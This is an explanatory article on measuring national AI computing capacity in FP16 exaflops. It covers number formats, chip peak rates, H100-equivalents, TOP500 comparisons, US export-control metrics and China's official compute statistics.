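# National AI compute in FP16 exaflops: can official figures be compared across countries?

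## What is an FP16 exaflop?

An FP16 exaflop is a computing speed of 10^18 (a billion billion) arithmetic operations per second on numbers stored in 16 bits each. FP16 is short for 16-bit floating point, a number format also known as half precision. Governments, chip makers and analysts use the unit to state how much artificial intelligence (AI) hardware a country, company or data centre has. Chips process shorter numbers faster than longer ones, so a total in exaflops is ambiguous unless its publisher states the format.

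China publishes a national total several times a year. In April 2026 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) put the country's AI computing power at 1,882 exaflops. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post story, calculated that this was more than 6,000 times the Chinese capacity on the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The two figures can't be compared directly, as the article notes, because they measure different things. The United States has no official national total, because private companies own most of its AI infrastructure and measure it by differing standards.

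### Operations, rates and amounts

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOPS is the number of these operations per second. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) uses FLOP/s for this rate, which is harder to misread.

A teraFLOPS (TFLOPS) is 10^12 operations per second, a petaFLOPS (PFLOPS) is 10^15 and an exaFLOPS (EFLOPS) is 10^18. One EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS, or a million TFLOPS. A single AI chip reaches between a few hundred TFLOPS and a few PFLOPS, so chip makers give its speed in TFLOPS, while ministries give national totals in EFLOPS.

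EFLOPS measures a rate and FLOP measures an amount, like speed and distance. A machine that runs at one EFLOPS for a day performs 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP (86,400 seconds × 10^18 operations per second). Training an AI model takes a certain amount of computation, and a country's stock of chips determines how fast it can be done. A country with 10 EFLOPS can in principle do in 100 days what a country with 100 EFLOPS does in 10.

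Writers often use "FLOP" both for a total number of operations and for a rate per second. The chart in Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) uses "petaFLOP" for the total computation used to train a model. The American chip designer Nvidia (2022) used "exaFLOP" for the speed of a group of 256 chips. National capacity figures are always rates, however their publishers spell them.

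### How a number fits into sixteen bits

Computers store fractional numbers in a kind of scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent that sets the number's scale, and a fraction that gives its digits. FP16 uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction.

One third, for example, is 1.333… × 2^-2 in powers of two. The number is positive, so the sign bit is 0. FP16 adds 15 to the exponent to avoid storing negative values, so -2 becomes 13, or 01101 in binary. The leading 1 of 1.333… isn't stored because every ordinary number in this notation begins with 1. The remaining 0.333… goes in the ten-bit fraction field, which has steps of 1/1,024. The nearest step is 341, or 0101010101. The sixteen bits therefore represent 0.33325195, an error of about 0.02 per cent.

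BF16 (bfloat16) is another 16-bit number format. It has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits, so it covers a much wider range of values than FP16 but with less precision. Its exponent field is as wide as that of FP32, the 32-bit format that AI developers used before.

| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest number | One third, as stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.33333334 |
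| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.33325195 |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.33398438 |

BF16 stores one third with an error of about 0.2 per cent, eight times that of FP16. Many developers still prefer it, because in training the range of sizes a format can hold matters more than its precision. Training computes how a small change to each of a model's billions of internal numbers (its weights) would affect the model's errors. The results, called gradients, are often tiny. The smallest positive number FP16 can hold is about 0.00000006, and anything much below that becomes zero and contributes nothing to training. Developers who train in FP16 avoid this by scaling the calculation up by a large constant and dividing it out afterwards. BF16 has a wider range, so developers using it can mostly skip this step.

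AI training can tolerate errors of 0.2 per cent, which would be unacceptable in accounting or in simulating an aircraft wing. Developers estimate each gradient from a small random sample of the data, so it is noisy even before rounding. Each output of a matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI work, is also a sum of hundreds or thousands of products, so rounding errors in opposite directions partly cancel. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compare using lower precision to writing "$15 billion" instead of $15,228,349,053.84. The shorter figure takes less room and is accurate enough for many purposes.

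FP16 is not precise enough for every part of training, though. Near the value 1, neighbouring FP16 numbers lie about 0.001 apart, so adding an update of 0.0001 to a weight of 1 gives back exactly 1, and a thousand such updates in a row would change nothing. Developers therefore keep a master copy of the weights in FP32 and use 16 bits for the multiplications, which make up most of the arithmetic. This is called mixed-precision training, and a model described as "trained in FP16" can therefore have some of its numbers in FP32.

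Developers adopted each of these formats within a few years. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) examined the papers and code of 837 notable models and identified the training format of 272. FP16 and later BF16 each reached about half of models by the third year and became the default within five. The sample has limited coverage of leading recent models because many of their developers disclose little about training. Based on the earlier cycles, the study projected that 8-bit training would become standard around 2028. Leading labs seem to have moved sooner. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, major AI labs already use 8-bit formats widely for training as well as for running finished models.

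FP16 is therefore a slightly dated unit, but there is a decent case for keeping it. Pilz and colleagues needed one format to compare machines from 2019 to 2025. Using each machine's fastest format would have made computers of the early 2020s look stronger than they were, because hardly anyone trained in 8 bits then. They chose 16 bits, which 92 per cent of the machines supported, and accepted that this hides some of the gains from shorter number formats. A government that wants figures it can compare from year to year faces the same trade-off.

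### From one chip to a whole country

Peak performance is the rate a chip could reach if all its arithmetic units were busy all the time. The chip's maker calculates this rate by multiplication. The Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 528 tensor cores, which are units built for matrix arithmetic. Each can complete 1,024 half-precision operations per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these numbers gives about 989 trillion operations per second, or 0.989 PFLOPS.

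That figure applies only to matrix multiplication. In its preliminary 2022 specifications, Nvidia listed 1,000 TFLOPS of FP16 for the H100's tensor cores and 120 for its general-purpose units, so the chip does other arithmetic at roughly an eighth of its headline speed.

Nvidia's product page lists a higher figure for the H100, 1,979 TFLOPS for both FP16 and BF16, with an asterisk. According to a footnote on Nvidia's Chinese data sheet, this figure is "with sparsity" and halves without it. With sparsity, the chip skips multiplications by zero, provided the developer has arranged the zeros in a regular pattern, and Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them. Half of 1,979 is 989.5, which matches the multiplication above. This lower, dense figure is the right one for adding up capacity, since most training does not use sparsity.

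One EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS, and 1,000 divided by 0.989 is about 1,010. So one dense FP16 exaflop is about 1,010 H100s.

The number of H100s in an exaflop also depends on the version. The figures above are for the SXM version, which plugs into dedicated server boards. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a reference page for users of a university computing cluster, also lists a PCIe version, a card for ordinary servers, with 1,513 TFLOPS of sparse FP16. That is 757 TFLOPS dense, so an exaflop takes about 1,320 of these cards. If a press release mentions "1,000 H100s" without giving the version, the total is uncertain by about a quarter, even if the chip count is accurate. Nvidia's 256-chip "exaFLOP" from 2022 also uses H100s, but its speed is quoted in sparse FP8.

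To get from chips to a country, a statistician multiplies the number of chips of each type by the peak performance of that type and adds up the results:

capacity = (n₁ × p₁) + (n₂ × p₂) + (n₃ × p₃) + …

Here n₁ is the number of chips of the first type, p₁ is the peak performance of one of them, and so on for every type in the country. Pilz and colleagues define the performance of a single AI supercomputer the same way, as the advertised dense peak performance summed over its chips. Their largest entry for March 2025 is xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, a mix of H100s and H200s. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak performance, so the sum is 200,000 × 0.989 PFLOPS, or 198 EFLOPS. This is close to the 200 EFLOPS (2.0 × 10^20 FLOPS) that Pilz and colleagues give.

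If China's total of 1,882 EFLOPS is dense FP16, it equals the peak performance of about 1.9 million H100s. China does not own that many H100s. Its stock is a mixture of imported and domestic chips, many of them much weaker, and the total does not show how much each type contributes.

Each term in the sum can be wrong in its chip count or in its peak performance per chip, which is less certain than it looks. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reports several published specifications for the Ascend 910B, an AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei. The usual figure is 320 TFLOPS at 16 bits, but variants range from 280 to 400. The paper puts sales at roughly 600,000 chips over 2024 and 2025, which total 168 EFLOPS at the lowest specification and 240 at the highest. The difference of 72 EFLOPS is more than a third of Colossus.

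### Counting in H100s

Many analysts count compute in H100-equivalents (H100e) instead of exaflops. They divide a chip's peak performance by that of an H100 and multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI's version uses the dense 8-bit peak, which for the H100 is 1,979 TFLOPS. The H100's sparse FP16 peak is the same number, because 8-bit precision and sparsity each double the dense FP16 peak, so it is easy to make an error of a factor of two. The A100, the H100's predecessor, peaks at 624 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, so it counts as 0.315 H100e. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100e.

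Epoch AI says it uses the unit because a reference chip is easier to picture than a number of operations per second. A more practical advantage is that most outside estimates start from chip sales, which researchers can piece together from company accounts and press reports. The unit's definition also specifies the number format and that operations are counted as dense, so readers don't have to guess either from a headline.

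Epoch AI calculates H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's 8-bit performance by the H100's, while China's statisticians add up 16-bit performance. The difference usually does not matter, because most chips, including the H100, run twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16, so the ratio is the same in either format. The A100, for example, equals 0.315 H100e either way. For such chips, one dense FP16 exaflop equals about 1,010 H100e. The conversion is wrong only for chips whose 8-bit speed is more or less than twice their 16-bit speed.

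FP16 exaflops are a weaker measure for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives the example of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The H20 has fast memory but slow arithmetic. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts almost 1.5 million H20s as only 224,000 H100 equivalents, although the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at serving users. Growth rates also depend on the measure. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* rates chips with an index that includes memory and communication between chips. It finds 4.6-fold growth in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold for peak 8-bit arithmetic.

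Peak figures, whether in exaflops or H100e, do not account for the memory on each chip, the speed of the links between chips, the quality of the software that runs the chips, or how much of the hardware is in use.

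## How much does the figure change with the number format?

A chip has a separate peak rate for each number format, and the ratios between these rates differ from chip to chip. An AI chip's 8-bit rate is usually twice its FP16 rate. Its FP64 rate, which matters for scientific simulation, may be a fifteenth or a sixtieth of its FP16 rate, or zero. Doubling a country's FP16 total therefore gives a fair estimate of its FP8 total, but calculating its FP64 total requires a list of its chips.

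### Peak rates of nine processors

The rates below are in TFLOPS. In cells with two numbers, the first is the dense rate and the second is the sparse rate. INT8 and INT4 are whole-number formats that some chips offer in place of FP8 and FP4. An empty cell means that the specifications used for the table do not give that rate.

| Processor | FP64 | FP32 | FP16 | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
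| Nvidia A100 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 312 / 624 | 624 / 1,248 (INT8) | 1,248 / 2,496 (INT4) |
| Nvidia H100 | 67 | 67 | 989 / 1,979 | 1,979 / 3,958 | |
| Nvidia H20 | | | about 148 | about 296 | |
| Nvidia B200 | 37 | 75 | 2,250 / 4,500 | 4,500 / 9,000 | 9,000 / 18,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.2 | 75 | 2,250 / 4,500 | 4,500 / 9,000 | 14,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | none | | 280 to 400 | INT8 only | none |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | none | | 752 to 800 | INT8 only | none |
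| Huawei Ascend 950DT | | | 425 | 804 | 1,560 |
| LX2 (LineShine) | 60.3 | 120.6 | 241.2 | 960 (INT8) | |

The A100 rates come from Nvidia's data sheet, except the INT4 rates, which come from an Nvidia technical article. The H100 rates come from Nvidia's product page, with the sparse figures halved to get the dense ones. The rates for the B200 and B300, which are from Blackwell, the generation after the H100, come from Glenn Lockwood's reference pages on computing hardware. The H20 rates are calculated from ChinaTalk's count in H100-equivalents, in which one H20 equals about 0.15 H100s.

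The Ascend figures are less certain. The 910B's range covers several models that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in Huawei's documentation. The 910C combines two 910B dies (pieces of silicon) in one package. Blablová and Rahman (2025) put it at 752 TFLOPS in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives up to 800. The table's rates for the 950DT, Huawei's newest chip, are one-eighth of those on Huawei's *Atlas 800 AI Server* page for a server with eight of the chips.

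Chipmakers don't always count the same circuits, even within one number format. Each core of an Ascend chip has a matrix unit, which does most of the computation, and one or two smaller vector units. Huawei counted only the matrix units for the first Ascend 910, which gave 320 TFLOPS, but counted both kinds for the 910B. The older chip would have had 340 TFLOPS by the later method, so CSET attributes 20 TFLOPS of the 80 TFLOPS increase between the two chips to the change in counting. That difference of about 6 per cent is much smaller than the factor of two that sparsity can add.

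Sparse figures cause the most trouble when a maker mixes them with dense ones. For its GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 Blackwell chips, Nvidia lists a sparse FP4 rate of 1,440 PFLOPS and a dense one of 720. It lists only sparse rates for FP8 (720 PFLOPS) and FP16 (360 PFLOPS). The cabinet's dense FP16 capacity is 180 PFLOPS, half the listed number.

### Why FP8 is predictable and FP64 is not

Numbers half as long need half the wiring and half the memory traffic, so the same tensor core can take in twice as many per clock cycle. According to slides by Tirumala and Wong (2024) of Nvidia, one processing block of a Blackwell chip completes 4,096 multiply-accumulate steps (a multiplication and the addition that follows it) per cycle at FP16, 8,192 at FP8 and 16,384 at FP4. Sparsity doubles each of these counts.

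FP64 doesn't follow this pattern, because a multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles. FP64 units therefore take up a lot of silicon, and chip designers must decide how many to include. Simulations of weather or nuclear weapons need them, but AI models don't. Nvidia prioritized AI when it moved from the B200 to the B300. Lockwood gives both chips the same FP16 rate, but the B300's FP64 rate falls from 37 TFLOPS to 1.2 TFLOPS, while its dense FP4 rate rises from 9 PFLOPS to 14 PFLOPS.

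Throughput does not always double from FP16 to 8 bits either. It rises by a factor of 1.9 on the 950DT and four on the LX2. The B300 performs 4,500 trillion operations per second in FP8 but only 154 trillion in INT8, so "8-bit" is ambiguous for this chip.

Of the four formats, FP32 is the most likely to mislead. Nvidia's tensor cores do not multiply in true FP32. They offer TF32, a shortened format with FP32's range but only FP16's precision, which Nvidia advertises for single-precision work. An H100's "single-precision" rate could therefore be given as 67 TFLOPS in true FP32, about 495 in dense TF32 or 989 in sparse TF32. Older Chinese statistics used FP32, so the difference matters for any series that spans the switch from that format.

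### A supercomputer's processor beside an AI chip

LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, runs entirely on a Chinese processor called the LX2. In *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, Jack Dongarra (2026), a co-founder of the TOP500 ranking, gives the LX2's peak as 60.3 TFLOPS at FP64, 120.6 at FP32 and 241.2 at FP16. Each halving of the number of bits doubles the peak speed, as expected if the same circuits handle all three formats.

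Whether the H100 or the LX2 is faster depends on the number format. At FP16, the H100 is about four times as fast. At FP64 the two are nearly level, with 67 TFLOPS for the H100 and 60 for the LX2. At FP32, the LX2 is 1.8 times as fast as the H100.

The number format also changes how LineShine as a whole compares with the H100. LineShine has 22,680 nodes with two LX2s each, for a peak of 2.7 EFLOPS at FP64 and 11 EFLOPS at FP16. Matching that peak would take about 41,000 H100s at FP64 but 11,000 at FP16. In 8-bit operations, which Epoch AI uses for its H100-equivalents, it would take about 22,000, because the LX2's INT8 rate is four times its FP16 rate, while the H100's is only twice.

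The HPL-MxP benchmark measures how fast a computer solves a set of equations when it works mostly in short number formats and then refines the answer to FP64 accuracy. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), LineShine reached 7.92 EFLOPS on it, 3.6 times its speed in the FP64 version of the test. El Capitan, an American supercomputer with AMD accelerators, reached 16.7 EFLOPS, a gain of 9.2 times. LineShine had little room for a larger gain because its FP16 peak is only four times its FP64 peak.

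### What the TOP500 counts

The TOP500 ranks computers by High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves a large set of linear equations in FP64. The operator runs it across the whole machine and submits the speed. LineShine solved for 37,647,359 unknowns. That takes about 3.6 × 10^22 operations, so the run lasted about four and a half hours at an average of 2.198 EFLOPS.

An HPL run is a harder test than adding up data sheets. Eadline (2023), in *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word*, separates "achieved" from "aggregate" performance and points out that one failed node or bad network switch can ruin an HPL run. LineShine achieved 80 per cent of its peak and El Capitan 66 per cent. An aggregate figure, such as a national total, does not show that the chips can work together.

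Eadline was trying to explain news that China had 197 EFLOPS of computing power, when all the machines on the June 2023 TOP500 list together had 5.24. At the average speed of a listed machine, China would have needed around 18,000 supercomputers. Eadline consulted the industry analyst Addison Snell, who thought the Chinese figure probably used a shorter number format and included the data centres of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

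The ratio of 6,000 that The Star published in April 2026 comes from the same mismatch, but the number format explains only part of it. If 1,882 EFLOPS is 6,000 times China's TOP500 total, China's total on the list was about 0.3 EFLOPS. If all 1,882 EFLOPS came from H100s, their FP64 peak would be 127 EFLOPS, and at El Capitan's efficiency they would score about 84 EFLOPS on HPL, still some 270 times the listed total. Format and measurement together therefore account for a factor of a little over 20, and the rest comes from machines that nobody entered in the list.

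Entry to the list is voluntary, and Dongarra told the South China Morning Post in 2023 that Chinese institutions, once enthusiastic, had stopped submitting details of their most advanced machines as tensions and American export controls grew. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) reports that LineShine was the first new Chinese listing in three years. The machine contains no advanced AI chips, and Snell told Reuters that the surprise was that China wanted recognition for it. Adding LineShine's 2.198 EFLOPS to the earlier 0.3 would cut the ratio from 6,000 to roughly 750, although China's AI capacity had hardly changed.

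Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026) reports that the November 2026 list has 18 Chinese systems and 163 American ones. TOP500 (2026) notes that no other big Chinese system appeared. China may have no others, or it may have chosen not to enter them.

Many American AI machines are also missing from the TOP500, because most cloud companies do not submit theirs. xAI's Colossus is not listed either. With 200,000 chips at 67 TFLOPS each, it has an FP64 peak of about 13.4 EFLOPS, nearly five times LineShine's. According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), all 500 listed machines together score 19.57 EFLOPS, and only 27 were new, the fewest since the list began in 1993, because most new hardware goes to AI data centres. The TOP500 is therefore poor evidence of national AI capacity for both the United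 States and China, though it is good evidence of what the listed machines can do.

### Turning 1,882 exaflops into FP64

The Star also reported that China's 1,882 EFLOPS would fall to "roughly 120 to 230 exaflops" if adjusted to the TOP500 standard. It did not explain the method, but 1,882 divided by 120 is 15.7, and 1,882 divided by 230 is 8.2, so someone probably divided by 16 and by 8 and rounded the results.

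Dividing an FP16 figure by 16 to estimate FP64 performance is reasonable for some chips. The A100's ratio of FP16 to FP64 is exactly 16, and the H100's is 14.8. No processor in the table has a ratio near 8. The only one below 14 is the LX2, a supercomputer processor designed for FP64 work, which has a ratio of 4.

| If all 1,882 EFLOPS came from | FP16 divided by FP64 | FP64 peak, EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
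| LX2 | 4 | 470 |
| A100 | 16 | 118 |
| H100 | 14.8 | 127 |
| B200 | 61 | 31 |
| B300 | 1,875 | 1 |
| Ascend 910B or 910C | no FP64 | 0 |

Ascend chips are a large part of China's stock. Tom's Hardware lists FP32, HF32 (a Huawei variant of FP32), FP16, BF16 and INT8 for the Ascend 910 series, but not FP64. If Ascends supplied half of the 1,882 EFLOPS and A100s the other half, the FP64 peak would be about 59 EFLOPS. So an FP64 peak of 120 EFLOPS is close to the most that a stock of AI chips could deliver, and 230 EFLOPS would be possible only if a good part of the total came from processors like the LX2.

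Programmers can imitate a longer format in software, but the calculations run more slowly. The early Ascend 910A has 256 TFLOPS of FP16 and no matrix units for FP32. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) describes a way to approximate one FP32 matrix multiplication with three in FP16, which gives the equivalent of about 85 TFLOPS of FP32. Imitating FP64 would be much slower still, and peak figures do not count imitated formats.

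The two sources are better compared in FP16 than in FP64, because AI developers have no use for FP64. LineShine, the fastest machine on the TOP500, has a known FP16 peak of 11 EFLOPS, which is about 0.6 per cent of the national AI total of 1,882 EFLOPS.

### Multiplying by the bit length

Export officials in the United States need one number per chip that a maker cannot lower by switching formats. A legal limit in FP16 alone would miss a chip that was slow at FP16 and very fast at FP8. Their answer is Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's dense peak rate in TFLOPS by the length of the numbers in bits:

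TPP = peak rate × bit length

The H100's TPP, its speed multiplied by the number of bits in the format, is 989 × 16 = 15,824 at FP16 and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at FP8, the same apart from rounding. The B200's is 36,000 at FP16, FP8 and FP4. TPP is consistent across these formats because Nvidia's tensor cores run twice as fast when the number of bits is halved.

The American rules for counting operations on short numbers have changed before. An older measure, Composite Theoretical Performance, gave credit for these operations. Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it, on the grounds that it could not keep up with computer architecture and treated clusters of cheap microprocessors as equal to specialised machines. The new formula counted only operations of 64 bits or more. The government's 2022 definition of a supercomputer, quoted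 by KPMG (2022), requires at least 100 PFLOPS at FP64 or 200 PFLOPS at FP32 within a given volume. These thresholds imply a fixed FP32-to-FP64 ratio of two. The LX2 and the B200 have that ratio, but the B300's is about 60.

TPP became the main measure for chips the next year, when the government rewrote its controls in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and it is still in use. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of the H200 and less powerful chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains. That is about 1,310 TFLOPS in FP16, so the H200 qualifies and the B200 does not.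 The rule also caps memory bandwidth at 6,500 gigabytes per second, since a chip's usefulness depends on more than arithmetic speed.

TPP can also measure totals. Regulations reprinted by CustomsMobile require exporters applying for a licence to add up the TPP of every chip in the shipment. One dense FP16 exaflop is 16 million TPP, so 1,882 EFLOPS would be about 30 billion TPP. A government that published its total in TPP would not need to name a format.

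TPP depends less on the number format than exaflops do, but a national total in TPP would still need a rule for which format to use when a chip's TPP differs between formats. The B300's TPP is 36,000 from its FP16 rate and 56,000 from its FP4 rate. The H100's is only 4,288 from its FP64 rate, and the LX2's doubles from about 3,860 in FP16 to 7,680 in INT8. An export control can sensibly use the highest value, since its purpose is to catch strong chips. In a national total, the highest value could be one that most of the country's users never reach.

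### The move to FP8 and FP4

Nvidia has added a shorter format with almost every recent chip generation. It lists FP16 for Volta, BF16 for the A100's generation, FP8 for the H100's, and a 4-bit format called NVFP4 for Blackwell. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so NVFP4 stores a shared scaling factor for each group of 16 numbers and another for the whole block of data. Nvidia recommends NVFP4 for inference and reports that its accuracy often stays within about 1 per cent of FP8's, though this figure deserves some caution because Nvidia sells the chips.

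FP8 has spread to training as well. In August 2025 DeepSeek announced that the FP8 variant in its V3.1 model suited the next generation of Chinese chips. An engineer at the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads said in People's Daily's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) that FP8 doubles computing efficiency and cuts network traffic. According to the article, FP8's narrow range can also cause errors when many numbers are added. Developers therefore mix formats here too, so a training run "in FP8" does not do all its arithmetic at the full FP8 rate.

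Chip makers' headline figures have shifted to lower-precision formats. Nvidia's *DGX B200 Technical Specifications* (2026), the data sheet for a server with eight B200s, lists performance at FP4 and FP8 but not FP16, so a statistician has to halve the FP8 figure to get the FP16 rate. Nvidia advertises the GB300 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 later Blackwell chips, as 1.08 EFLOPS for inference (dense FP4) and 0.36 EFLOPS for training (dense FP8). Its dense FP16 rate is 0.18 EFLOPS.

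Huawei also switched number formats within one speech. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) said that a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs delivers 300 PFLOPS and that its successor, with 8,192 Ascend 950DTs, will deliver 8 EFLOPS in FP8. Xu gave no format for the 300 PFLOPS, but it comes to 781 TFLOPS per chip, which is the 910C's FP16 rate. According to the server specification, the 950DT's FP16 rate is 53 per cent of its FP8 rate, so the new system would deliver about 4.2 EFLOPS in FP16. The increase is therefore about 14-fold in FP16, compared with 27-fold when the two figures in the speech are compared directly.

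Two countries with equal FP16 totals could differ by a factor of two in how fast they can train a model in FP8, because some chips do not support FP8. In FP16, an H100 is 1.3 times as fast as an Ascend 910C. In FP8, the H100 reaches 1,979 TFLOPS, but the 910C has to do the same work in FP16 at about 752 TFLOPS, which makes the H100 2.6 times as fast. The gap is narrower for inference because the 910C can use INT8, which *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes as comparable in efficiency to native FP8 hardware.

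An FP16 total can also fall while a country's hardware improves. Huawei gave the Ascend 950 a smaller logic area than the 910C, as Epoch AI notes, and focused on short number formats and memory. If a data centre replaced 10,000 910Cs with 10,000 950DTs, its FP16 capacity would drop from 7.5 EFLOPS to about 4.3. But each new chip could run FP4 models at 1,560 TFLOPS, and the old chips do not support FP4.

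## What does China's official figure count?

China's official figure for AI computing power was 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026. It adds up the FP16 rates of the AI chips in data centres, and it probably covers only data centres whose operators report to the government. The agencies announce it without a full definition. The series also has a break in early 2025, when the stated capacity rose more than eightfold in three months, so figures from before and after it are not comparable.

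### The published series

Two agencies publish most of the numbers. MIIT, which regulates telecoms and data centres, announces them at press conferences and industry events. The National Data Administration (NDA), under the country's economic planning ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), puts them in a yearly report on digital development. Both agencies use the term 智能算力, "intelligent computing power", for AI capacity. The national total also includes supercomputing and general-purpose computing on ordinary processors.

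| End of | All computing, EFLOPS | AI capacity, EFLOPS | Format stated | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 230 | | none, probably FP32 | CAICT |
| December 2024 | 280 | 90 | FP32 (for the total) | NDA, MIIT |
| March 2025 | | 748 | none | MIIT |
| June 2025 | | 788 | none | MIIT |
| December 2025 | | 1,590 | FP16 | NDA |
| March 2026 | | 1,882 | FP16 | MIIT, NDA |
| June 2026 | | 2,185 | FP16 | MIIT |
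| July 2026 | | over 2,450 | FP16 | NDRC or NDA |
| September 2026 | | 2,592 | none | MIIT |
| 2030 (target) | | 9,800 | none | MIIT |

The 2023 total is from *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024 年）* (2025), a yearly study by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), MIIT's research institute. For 2024, the National Data Administration (NDA) report *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gives 280 EFLOPS, labelled FP32. China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) gives MIIT's figure of 90 EFLOPS for AI. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) quotes the 788 figure from a speech by MIIT vice-minister Xiong Jijun. Gao's *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026) takes the December 2025 figure from the NDA's next yearly report.

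The 2026 figures are better documented. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives MIIT's March figure, and CGTN (2026) reported the same number, labeled FP16, from an NDA event a week later. Xinhua (2026) reported the June figure in the National Bureau of Statistics' newspaper, and ITHome's *工信部：我国已建成 5G 基站 525.4 万座* (2026) copied the September figure from the official press conference transcript. The July figure is the least well supported. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, relayed it from the South China Morning Post and credited it to the NDRC. 0dev's *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS* (2026), a short online summary, credits it to the NDA instead and labels it FP16.

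MIIT gave no number format for its June 2025 figure of 788 EFLOPS, but its later statements imply FP16. Xinhua reported that capacity grew by 177 per cent in the year to June 2026. Multiplying 788 by 2.77 gives 2,183, almost exactly the 2,185 that MIIT labelled FP16, so the ministry evidently uses the same format for both figures.

### The jump in early 2025

AI capacity rose from 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 to 748 at the end of March 2025. *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2025) gives MIIT's figure for March and also states that AI made up 35 per cent of the country's computing power. These figures are inconsistent, because if 748 EFLOPS were 35 per cent, the total would be 2,137 EFLOPS, nearly eight times what the NDA reported for three months earlier. The 35 per cent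 appears to be carried over from the old series, in which AI had a 32 per cent share and the government was aiming for 35.

None of these announcements mentions a change of method. The rise could come from a change of number format, new chips, or data centres that the old count missed.

The number format almost certainly changed, since the 2024 total is in FP32 and the later AI figures are in FP16. The usual conversion doubles the FP32 figure, from 90 to 180 exaflops, which leaves most of the jump unexplained. Doubling is only right for some chips and some definitions of FP32. Nvidia's chips are much faster in TF32 than in true FP32, and nobody has published which rate China's statisticians used.

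| If the old figure used | FP16 rate divided by FP32 rate | 90 EFLOPS becomes |
|---|---|---|
| H100s, dense TF32 | 2 | 180 |
| H100s, true FP32 | 14.8 | about 1,330 |
| A100s, true FP32 | 16 | 1,440 |

The actual increase was 8.3-fold, which lies between these cases. The format change might therefore explain only about 90 of the extra 658 EFLOPS. It could also explain all of them if the old count mixed the two kinds of FP32 or included many chips with ratios in between. Settling this would require a list of the chips and the rate used for each.

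New chips can explain only a small part of the 658 EFLOPS increase. Adding that much would take about 665,000 H100s, which American export rules barred Nvidia from selling to China. ChinaTalk's count of almost 1.5 million H20s comes to about 222 EFLOPS, and Epoch AI's estimate of Ascend 910B sales over 2024 and 2025 comes to 240 EFLOPS at the highest specification. The total is about 460 EFLOPS, and China did not receive all of these chips in one quarter. MIIT's next figure is also hard to reconcile with a building boom, since capacity grew by only 40 EFLOPS from March to June 2025.

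Wider coverage probably explains a good part of the jump. At the end of 2023, CAICT counted 230 EFLOPS of computing infrastructure but 435 EFLOPS when it added up server shipments, so the infrastructure count may have missed a lot of equipment. The journalist Gu reported that the market research company IDC put China's AI capacity at 725 EFLOPS for 2024, close to MIIT's 748 for March 2025. IDC's growth rate for 2024 was 74 per cent, far less than the eightfold jump.

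The government also changed how it collects the data at about the right time. For the 2023 survey, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2024) asked data-centre companies to email a form and post a stamped paper copy. For the 2024 survey, it told them to register each centre in a national online system by 13 January 2025 (*上海市经济信息化委关于开展 2024 年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知*, 2025). The online register could well have brought in centres that the earlier survey missed. But the minimum size of centre stayed the same, and the notice does not link the register to the headline EFLOPS figure.

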